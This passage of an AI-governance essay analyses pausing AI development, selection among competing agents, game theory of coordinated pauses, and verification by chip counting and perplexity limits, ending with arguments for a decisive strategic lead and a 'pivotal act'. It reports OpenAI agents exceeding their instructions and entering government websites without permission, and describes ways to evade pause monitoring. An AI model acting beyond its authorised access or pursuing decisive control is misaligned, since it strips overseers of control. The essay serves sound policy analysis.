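2. Institutions could restrain this competition, but people need years to build them.
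3. A slowdown would give people those years.
4. People would use the years well.

If all four premises hold, slowing down makes sense unless the delay does more harm than it prevents. Much of the support for this argument comes from people who worry about losing control of AI, and some of that support does not apply to it.

Hendrycks argues that anyone who thinks natural selection will hardly affect AI has to show that agents will adapt slowly, that there will be few different kinds and that they will not compete much. This asks a little too much, because any one of the three might be enough. For example, selection cannot act on identical agents, however fiercely they compete. Still, none of the three looks likely in late 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the path from human-level to far superhuman AI, similarly argues that lasting rivalry between groups favours whatever technology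 makes a group more competitive, regardless of its effect on human welfare.

Hendrycks also argues for acting before agents become widespread, because people who depend on an agent cannot easily stop using it, even if they come to dislike what it does. He compares this to the internet, which nobody could now shut down and redesign to be more secure, because too many people would have to coordinate.

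### What the institutions would do

A legislature that wants freight companies to keep their human reviewers needs inspectors who can tell whether a person read each contract or an agent merely recorded that someone had. It also needs courts that can fine a cheating company more than it saves by cheating. Governments already verify and enforce rules this way in many industries, but an agent can negotiate thousands of contracts a day on a computer in another country, where the inspectors cannot go.

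The legislature would also need rules on copying agents and on liability for what they do. It could require a licence for every agent a company runs above a certain number, or forbid agents to start new copies of themselves. It could decide whether the owner, the developer or whoever wrote the instructions pays when an agent makes a ruinous deal. If none of them pays, a company gains by running reckless agents, since it keeps the profits while others bear the losses. Making the owner pay would remove some of that advantage, much as Bostrom's tax on grasping agents would.

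Foreign carriers could still undercut everyone, so rival governments need better ways to bargain, such as deposits they forfeit if they break a treaty, or AI negotiators.

### Pausing training and limiting deployment

Calls to slow down usually concern the training of stronger models. The 2023 open letter asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, but not to stop using GPT-4. A deployment limit would instead restrict the agents that already exist, for example by capping how many copies a company may run or by requiring a person's signature on large payments.

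Selection among existing agents continues during a training pause, because developers and users still keep or replace agents according to how they perform after release. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes this pressure from training and expects that it could become more important. In the simulated markets of Pilgrim and colleagues, selection drastically changed the agents' accuracy while the underlying model stayed the same. During a pause, freight companies could still compare instructions, tools and levels of human review, and copy whatever won the most business.

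A training pause would still slow selection in some ways. Companies would reconsider which agents they use less often, since the release of a new model often prompts them to do so. They also could not hand over jobs that no current agent can do. But developers who could no longer use their chips for training would probably use some of them to run more agents, which would intensify the competition.

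Deployment limits address selection more directly, but they are harder to introduce because they take away something people already use and pay for. They are also harder to enforce, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, while a small company can run an agent on a few.

A slowdown should therefore begin with training if the main fear is a dangerous new system, and with deployment if the main fear is selection. Hendrycks fears both, but the pause he wants would cover only the biggest training runs. It would freeze the agents' abilities but otherwise leave the competition he described in 2023 largely unchanged.

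### When delay helps

Even a slowdown that reduced selection would help only if institutions improved in the meantime. In the earlier example, grasping agents start at 1% of the population and make up half of it after 48 rounds, which takes 12 years at four rounds a year. If governments are ready to restrain them after 15 years, 60 rounds have passed and the grasping share is 75%. If a slowdown halves the pace to two rounds a year and governments are still ready after 15 years, only 30 rounds have passed and the share is about 15%. But if the slowdown also halves the pace at which governments prepare, they are ready after 30 years, when 60 rounds have passed and the share is again 75%.

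If governments need 15 years regardless of what the agents do, they will be ready after only 30 rounds, when the grasping share is 15%. But if governments learn only from experience, and need to see 60 rounds of agents competing before they know what to do, they will be ready after 30 years instead of 15, and the grasping share will be 75%, the same as without the slowdown.

| How institutions mature | Ready without a slowdown | Ready with a slowdown |
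|---|---|---|
| With calendar time only | Year 15, grasping share 75% | Year 15, grasping share 15% |
| With experience only | Year 15, grasping share 75% | Year 30, grasping share 75% |
| Half with each | Year 15, grasping share 75% | Year 20, grasping share 31% |

The general rule is simple. Suppose institutions complete a fraction a of their preparation in each calendar year and a fraction b in each round, and that there are r rounds a year. The number of rounds that pass before they are ready is:

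1 / (b + a / r)

Slowing down reduces r, which raises a / r and lowers the number of rounds. If a is zero, the number of rounds is 1 / b at any speed. The formula also assumes that governments keep the power to act in the meantime. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that they could lose it if chips and algorithms spread too widely.

Some preparation clearly depends on time. Parliaments need time to pass laws and ratify treaties, and agencies need time to hire inspectors. Other preparation depends on experience with AI. Judges learn who should be held responsible for an AI agent's actions by hearing disputes about agents, and engineers learn which failures to test for by seeing failures happen. Amodei's complaint that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from amounts to a claim that experience matters and time does not. He was talking about alignment research, and for laws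 and treaties it is more plausible that both matter. Delay would then help, though by less than its supporters might hope.

### How fast institutions move

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of talks, governments at the United Nations in Geneva agreed to start working out rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. They set a 2028 deadline but did not promise to make the rules binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying "diplomats are very slow". The convention behind the talks works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

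This is close to what worries people about selection, since an army that waits for an officer's decision may lose to one that doesn't. But the 13 years do not show how long diplomats need to write rules. Advocacy groups blame the delay largely on Russia, which, like the United States, wants a freer hand to develop such weapons. A slowdown gives governments more time, but these governments already had enough time and lacked the willingness to agree. If their rivalry causes that unwillingness, another 13 years might end the same way.

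The European Union's AI Act better shows how long willing lawmakers take to regulate AI. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the EU published the final version in July 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. If the EU does not postpone them again, the law will take full effect about seven years after it was proposed.

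One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to write these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026 and are still working on the rest.

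The EU was much quicker to postpone the duties than to prepare for them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that Brussels only bought itself more time. Someone who wanted stricter rules could make the same complaint. The pause argument also implies that the EU delayed the wrong thing, because it postponed the rules while the agents kept operating.

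Institutions can move faster when they impose fewer obligations. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes what followed the open letter of March 2023. Later that year, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised the risk of catastrophe from frontier AI. By May 2024, 14 months after the letter, eleven countries and the EU had agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. But the declaration was not binding, and the institutes mainly study and test models.

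Governments can also do hard things quickly in an emergency. Carlsmith borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. During the Second World War, the Allies mobilised between 60 and 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. But they were responding to a danger they could see. Selection is unlikely to prompt a similar effort, because there may be little to see in its early rounds.

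### Carlsmith's case for restraint

In a 2026 essay, Carlsmith defends what he calls capability restraint, meaning slowing or stopping AI development when safety requires it. He starts from cases in which humanity survives only if it slows down. Some opponents of restraint admit that such cases are realistic, and he says their position then amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants governments and companies at least to develop the ability to slow down in case the evidence gets worse.

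He would rather have standards that developers must meet at each new level of capability than a single long pause after which the race resumes. A regulator could approve the next step as well as forbid it, as an aviation regulator does for aircraft without building any itself. He is fairly hopeful that a government could do this for companies on its own territory, but much less hopeful about rival states, where nobody is neutral enough to inspect everyone's secrets. Still, he thinks a country might choose to go slowly if it expected its rival to do the same, because winning would be worth little if it caused a catastrophe.

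This model suits the freight companies well. If they all operate in one country, its government can require reviewers without giving anyone new power over the rest of the world. It can also tighten the rules in stages as agents take on more work, so inspectors gain experience during the slowdown. In the formula, b would keep contributing.

But Carlsmith is writing about loss of control, and he warns that buying time for technical research differs from buying time for general preparation. It is harder to tell when a society is ready than when researchers have solved a technical problem. Technical knowledge also rarely gets worse while people wait, but a few companies or governments could accumulate power during a pause. Anyone who argues from selection for a slowdown has to explain why these differences do not matter.

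He also thinks that an international pause is more likely to last a few years than several decades. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the paused leaders' computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Slower progress during a pause would probably lengthen these times, but AI systems that do research could shorten them. A few years might be enough to pass a law on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions, but it would not have been enough for the EU to bring the whole AI Act into effect.

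A slowdown has drawbacks even if everyone obeys it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a four-year delay would lead to about 240 million deaths. Bostrom argued in 2026, on grounds like these, that people alive today should want a slowdown of a few years at most, even if they consider superintelligence very dangerous. Carlsmith adds that an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war or something else unrelated to AI could ruin civilisation during the delay, and he puts the chance of this at about 0.1% a year.

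On this simple model, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than the background risk of waiting that year. This threshold is between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much one cares about future generations. Carlsmith thinks alignment research could easily exceed it each year for at least the first few years.

It is less clear that building institutions could reduce risk fast enough to justify delay. Suppose that 15 years of work on them reduced the chance of a ruinous evolutionary future by 10 percentage points, or about 0.67 points a year. That is well above the 0.1% annual risk to civilisation but below the 0.75% annual risk of death for the average living person. People alive today also have less to fear from selection, since its worst effects might come long after they die. The selection argument for delay therefore depends more on concern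 for future generations than the argument about loss of control does.

### A proposal to halt

The most detailed plan for a long halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence likely to be fatal if built with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the limit would forbid training runs that are already common.

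The coalition would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but consider it unavoidable. They estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so a limit on training alone would soon have little effect. They want the halt to last until alignment researchers have had several years of success, experts agree that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. Governments could add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment or to the concentration of power. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they plan for one that lasts decades.

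The agreement would allow people to keep using existing AI, so it would not stop selection among today's agents. Companies could keep copying the most profitable ones throughout the halt. Scher and colleagues explain that controls on running AI would be more invasive than controls on training it, and they want the halt to start before any model is dangerous enough to require controls on running it. That makes sense if the danger lies in a future model, but it doesn't address the freight companies, whose agents are already good enough to replace reviewers.

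The halt would nevertheless create some of the monitoring system that a deployment limit needs. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in monitored facilities. Inspectors would track new chips and check whether owners were training models or running them. They could also be told to count the agents each company ran, although they would miss agents on smaller clusters.

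A common objection is that computing power would accumulate during a halt and cause a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year while large training runs stopped for four years. Developers would end up with 16 times as many chips. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, or 81-fold in total, the first big training run after the halt could be equivalent to one nearly 1,300 times larger than any before it. Institutions would have spent four years preparing for today's agents, only to face very different ones.

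Banning research as well as training would remove most of the factor of 81, but the chips would remain. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling them, so that a country that broke the agreement might need a decade to rebuild, but decided against it to keep existing AI available. A better remedy for the jump is to lift the limit gradually. If the coalition doubled the permitted size of a training run every six months, developers would take two years to use a sixteenfold stock of chips, and regulators could stop at any step. Gradual lifting would not prevent the chips' owners from running 16 times as many agents during the four years.

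The halt would also require verification and enforcement from the first day, so it cannot provide the time to build them. Scher and colleagues partly address this by proposing stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between governments, but they admit that the political will does not yet exist. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a plan for a "pause button" on very large training runs, likewise assumes that the technical safeguards will mature in time and that governments will cooperate.

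### Whether people would use the time

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that had published a dire forecast about AI the year before, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons for about 14 years without agreeing on a binding rule, so 14 years of preparation for AI might not go better.

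Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what to prepare. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in work, government and culture. It surveys the remedies and finds no "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*). It also argues that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough. The lack of a plan can be a reason to delay, since people need time to find one, but it is also a reason to doubt that they would know when to end the delay.

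A slowdown with no end date gives its supporters little reason to hurry in building the institutions, and Carlsmith warns against demanding near-certainty before lifting one, because the background risks continue in the meantime. But if the slowdown ended automatically when the institutions were late, its opponents would have a reason to obstruct them. A company could, for example, challenge every inspection in court until the deadline passed. Restrictions could instead lapse only when a particular institution works, so that companies wanting to run more agents would also want the inspectors hired. Even this would fail if the companies could persuade the government to approve an inspectorate that did nothing.

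Institutions that a single country can create alone are probably the quickest to build. A law that makes owners legally responsible for what their agents do requires no treaty and no inspection of foreign data centres. It would restrain the freight companies a little whether or not anyone stopped training new models, and judges would gain experience from the first case onward.

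## Whether a pause can hold when rivals gain by breaking it

A court can make every freight company in its country obey a liability law, but no court has that power over all frontier developers, because they work in rival countries. A pause across the whole frontier therefore lasts only while each developer prefers to keep it. If the cautious developers stop and the reckless ones continue, the reckless ones gain customers, staff and better models. After a few such pauses, only developers who never stop would remain at the frontier, and the policy meant to contain selection would have failed because of it.

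### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two developers each decide whether to hold back or race. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Racing scores more whatever the rival does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, so both race and get 1 point each, although both would rather have 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses it to explain why no American lab feels able to slow down alone.

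These points leave out the danger that motivates a pause. Suppose that if one or both developers race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each loses 30 points. Each developer's expected payoff then falls by 3 points in every outcome except joint restraint.

| A developer's payoff | No disaster possible | 10% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 | 2 |
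| Both race | 1 | −2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −3 |

With the danger included, a developer whose rival holds back gets 3 points for holding back too and 2 for racing. If the rival races, racing is still the better reply. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if nobody leaves his post to chase a hare. The hunters can cooperate without threats, but they need confidence in one another. With these numbers, holding back makes sense if the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. This is harder in larger groups. If there are four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them could break the pause, each must be about 84% likely to hold back for there to be a 50% chance that all four do.

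The probability of disaster determines which game a developer is in. At 5%, the expected loss is only 1.5 points, so racing alone is worth 3.5 and the prisoner's dilemma returns. The game changes at a probability of about 6.7%. Two developers who disagree only about the odds of disaster could therefore act differently, with one keeping a pause and the other breaking it.

People in the industry seem to disagree in this way. Leo Gao of OpenAI, quoted in Axios, thinks that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Huang wants companies to run as fast as they can. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, the company says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, as a player in a stag hunt would. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, because it gains most by persuading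 everyone else to stop. Only actions that require a developer to sacrifice something can therefore distinguish the two.

### How long cheating stays hidden

A pause lasts for months or years, so each developer can threaten to resume racing permanently if it catches the other cheating. We can see when this threat works in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The discount factor δ is today's value of a point that arrives one period later. It is below 1 because people are impatient and the contest may be over by then.

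A developer that keeps the pause gets 3 points every period, which adds up to 3 / (1 − δ). A cheater gets 5 points a period for k periods, until its rival notices, and 1 point a period after that. Its total is (5 × (1 − δ^k) + δ^k) / (1 − δ). Comparing the two totals, keeping the pause is at least as good as cheating when:

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

T is the payoff for cheating alone, R the payoff for joint restraint and P the payoff for joint racing. If these are 5, 3 and 1, then (T − R) / (T − P) = 2 / 4 = 0.5. If the rival notices cheating after one period, the pause holds when the discount factor is at least 0.5. If the rival takes four periods to notice, the discount factor must be at least about 0.84, since 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

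For the pause to hold, the time after cheating is discovered must still matter to a developer at least half as much as the present. Suppose discovery takes a year. Even a perfectly patient developer would cheat if it thought that someone would probably win the race outright within that year. The developers who expect superintelligence soonest are therefore the hardest to hold to a pause, unless they also fear it enough to be in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause as long as the others do.

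The threat also deters cheating only if getting caught leaves the cheater worse off than keeping to the pause. Anthropic points out that a developer who continues while others pause could inherit the lead. If a cheater kept part of that lead after discovery, it might get 2.5 points a period instead of 1. For the pause to hold, the discount factor would then have to be at least 0.8 if discovery took one period, and about 0.95 if it took four. The threat would not deter a cheater that could expect 3 points or more a period after discovery.

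False alarms could end a pause even if nobody had cheated. If inspectors wrongly reported cheating once in every 20 quarters, a threat to race forever would end the average pause after about five years. The developers could instead agree to race for two periods after a breach and then resume the pause, but this is a weaker threat. Even if cheating were discovered after only one period, the threat would deter it only when the discount factor was at least 0.62, compared with 0.5 for permanent retaliation.

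### Plans for stopping together

In 2023, six months after the open letter, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Coordinated pausing*. They proposed that developers test every frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or manipulating people. If a model failed, its developer would stop training and selling it and similar models, restrict access to similar models already on sale, and stop publishing related research. It would also warn the other developers, who would take the same steps with their own similar models. Everyone would resume once the developer had found the cause and put safeguards in place.

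Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to hold developers to a pause: public pressure, an agreement among the companies, a single auditor testing everyone's models, and a law. Public pressure is the weakest, and would probably be enough only if most developers already believed they were in a stag hunt, where each does best by pausing if the others pause too. A shared auditor can detect cheating sooner because it sees inside every company. A law with large fines reduces the gain from cheating, so it can also restrain a developer who thinks the danger is small.

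Competition law generally treats an agreement between rivals to withhold products as a cartel, and Alaga and Schuett thought antitrust was among the main obstacles to a pause. They suggested that a third party could relay warnings between developers. Three years later, Amodei described some forms of coordination as legally challenging and thought they would need government support. Open-weight models are another obstacle, because developers can't withdraw them after release.

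The July 2026 break-ins resembled the events the scheme was designed for. Amodei argued that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. But no agreement obliged OpenAI's rivals to stop, and nobody had settled what counted as a failure or which other models were similar, two questions Alaga and Schuett had left open.

Anthropic's June post sets out conditions for a much broader pause. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. As evidence that this is possible in principle, Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. It adds that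 such arrangements took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long. One company could pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change who leads.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

OpenAI soon tested the last of these claims. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the July break-ins had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August the company announced a slowdown, which *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath 2026) describes as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the break-ins and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might cross the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability.

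OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again in late September, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that it also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and OpenAI had not yet balanced this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI later said the training pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

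These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can stop briefly without collapsing, but weak evidence about long pauses, since the September one lasted less than two weeks. OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough. It may have lost unusually little by pausing, since a company without enough chips to serve its customers loses less by training fewer models. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had already stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because demand for Astra was straining its computers.

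OpenAI tried to turn the pause into a rule. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. It admits that it cannot yet make this documentation as rigorous as that for aircraft or nuclear plants.

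Anthropic took smaller steps on 30 November, promising not to use any new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days after training it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Investors evidently did not expect these steps to cost the company much, perhaps because the steps were so small.

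The statistician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who should stop the car but has only slowed from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude separate us from the point of greatest danger. Waiting 14 days for each would add up to 12 weeks, assuming nothing else could proceed in the meantime. Under the proposed law, the waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

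Anthropic may also have waited at a convenient moment. A company in the lead has reason to like a pause that keeps everyone in their current places, and a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), notes that by November Anthropic had an unreleased model well ahead of the strongest one it was selling. Karpf (2026) makes a related objection to Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is winning and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

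### Verification by counting chips

A developer that suspects its rivals of cheating needs a way to check. Anthropic considers this harder for AI than for other technologies, because training runs use general-purpose equipment and are much easier to hide than missile silos. Most proposals therefore have inspectors count specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few manufacturers, and use the count to estimate the largest training run anyone could carry out.

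Enforcing a pause by tracking chips works only while dangerous models need a great many of them. In early December, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models starting at 10^26 operations, so its threshold, which is intended to catch the most powerful models, would miss some of them.

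An Nvidia H100 chip performs very roughly 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 26,000 chips three months. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the chips would cost about $800 million. A government might be able to hide a project of that size, but a criminal gang could not. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, 2,900 chips costing about $90 million would be enough to reach the same ability two years later. Inspectors would therefore find it harder each year to detect violations of a pause that stopped training but allowed research.

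In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous writer backslashN concludes that Kaplan's figure is a problem for most international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. Some plans would let developers publish better training methods, assuming that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them, but unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. A reply to the post notes that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the largest ones may have exceeded the figure. A rogue project would also have to discover or steal the methods that let Anthropic train with so little computing power. The figure is much less of a problem for Scher and colleagues' plan, because their limit of 10^24 operations is a hundred times lower and they would also restrict research. It mainly shows that a limit has to be low and keep falling, which makes the limit more intrusive.

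### Verification by measuring models

Inspectors could measure models directly instead of counting chips. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure of the next word or fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures, which gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, credits the company with doing so at a real disadvantage to itself, which makes this one of the few times any developer has accepted a disadvantage to send a signal.

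Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's figures, but he warned that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same perplexity after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability, largely because o3 had much more reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

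Developers can also fake a model's perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a developer who trains a powerful model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would look useless by this measure. Auditors would easily catch this trick, but they would need access to the training data and code to catch subtler ones.

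Larsen and colleagues are more worried that a company breaking the limit could apply all the improvements it had saved up during the pause at once. In the repeated game, T, the payoff for cheating, would then grow with every month the pause lasts. They still favour Pachocki's proposal as a start, provided an outside party judges compliance, and would add limits on research into better pretraining methods.

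Outside inspectors working within each company would help with all of these problems. Amodei calls these embedded evaluators, who have access much like an employee's, the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things for them to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. An evaluator who checked the use of computing power every day could spot a forbidden training run in weeks instead of a year, which would make the threat of retaliation much stronger.

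The first results show why rivals may find it hard to verify a pause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But rivals most need convincing that a pause is holding, and they are also the people from whom a company most wants to hide its methods, so they would have to trust METR. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so false alarms are a real possibility even with excellent access.

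Embedded evaluators also see only the companies that let them in, so they can't find a secret project in a country that has not admitted them.

### Whether a few leaders could simply agree

These arrangements may seem excessive when so few people would need to agree. Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind lead four of the most important developers, and all of them have said that AI could be extremely dangerous. Some observers ask what stops the four from agreeing to a joint pause, calling China's leader, and leaving the details of inspection to their staff. They have done harder things, and few people have better access to governments.

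Events in September 2026 partly support this view. Altman told OpenAI staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, and both he and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing. The White House meeting later that month gave the companies another chance to talk. Amodei says the resulting accord encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it did not commit anyone to slow down.

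The leaders of AI companies may have less power to pause than it seems. A chief executive answers to investors who have paid for rapid growth, and Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. A leader who stopped might soon lose the job to somebody who wouldn't. Musk has more freedom because he owns more of his company, but he still needs other people's money to build data centres.

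Ambition could also prevent a deal. Suppose that two leaders can share the future equally by pausing. If they race instead, each has a 49% chance of taking everything, and there is a 2% chance that both lose everything. A leader who cared only about the expected share would pause, since 50% is slightly more than 49%. A leader who thought half the future was much less than half as good as all of it would race. Better verification would not change that preference, although a higher estimate of the danger might.

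Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave out China, whose government has dismissed pacing. Amodei's description of pacing helps explain why. He argues that it would give developers time without sacrificing the United States' lead, and he wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls that deny it the best chips. If joint restraint fixed China in second place, it might be worth only 0.5 points to China, compared with 1 for joint racing. No discount factor could then make the agreement hold, because China would prefer the racing that was threatened as punishment for breaking it. To change this, the United States would have to offer China something, most obviously the chips it withholds.

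Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take precautions without a treaty, and can slow China by other means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. Their argument supports a limited American slowdown while the lead lasts, but not a global pause. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each government could then learn of the other's accidents sooner, which could make the dangers of racing harder to dismiss, but the hotline would not reveal a training run that either wanted to hide.

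## The case for one careful developer taking a decisive lead

A developer that cannot trust its rivals to stop could instead try to get so far ahead that their choices no longer matter. Nobody could then undercut its precautions, and it could end the competition for everyone. People who fear selection can therefore argue for speed, using four premises:

1. Competition among many powers will eventually erode most of what people value.
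2. One actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all the others if it chooses.
3. A careful actor can be the one that gains it, and can stay careful along the way.
4. The order this actor would set up is better than continued competition.

People who want to slow AI down until institutions are ready also accept the first premise. Racing might make the developer less cautious, which would defeat the third premise, and a single power might govern badly, which would defeat the fourth. Both dangers depend on whether anyone can get that far ahead.

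### From the Gardener to the pivotal act

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) describes multipolar traps, in which each competitor gains an edge by sacrificing something of value until everyone has sacrificed it and nobody is ahead. The freight companies that drop their human reviewers are in such a trap. A strict government could forbid the sacrifice at home, but Alexander expects its society to lose out to foreign rivals that allow it. He concludes that the only way out is to install "a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". He meant a benevolent superintelligence, and he thought Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) showed that one was within reach.

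Carlsmith quotes Alexander weighing perfect coordination, which risks a Stalin, against complete freedom, which leaves everybody stuck in the traps. Alexander calls this a really hard problem but still chooses the Gardener. Carlsmith would first like to know how uncompetitive goodness is, how much very intelligent agents would coordinate without a ruler, and where today's economy would go if nobody steered it. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* attacks the first premise more directly. It argues that Alexander assumes people are entirely selfish, and suggests that making them 95% selfish would be enough for niceness to win. A little unselfishness could free the ten grocers, but it would not protect them from a rival who takes advantage of it.

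Bostrom's book explained how a single AI could gain so much power. He observed that the leader in past technology races was usually a few months or a few years ahead. If an AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, it would finish before the second project had begun the same change, and the first project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. If the change took decades, several projects would probably go through it at the same time. Bostrom worried mainly that the winning AI would have the wrong goals, though he also described the erosion that might follow if nobody won.

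In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) sees a lead mainly as a limited time in which to act. He expects that two years after one project can build an AI able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, because GPUs, the chips that run AI, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He argues that the first project cannot save anyone by building something weak and safe, since a careless rival could still build something deadly six months later. It would have to carry out a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops everyone else from building such an AI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, which he does not advocate and calls a mild overestimate of the power required.

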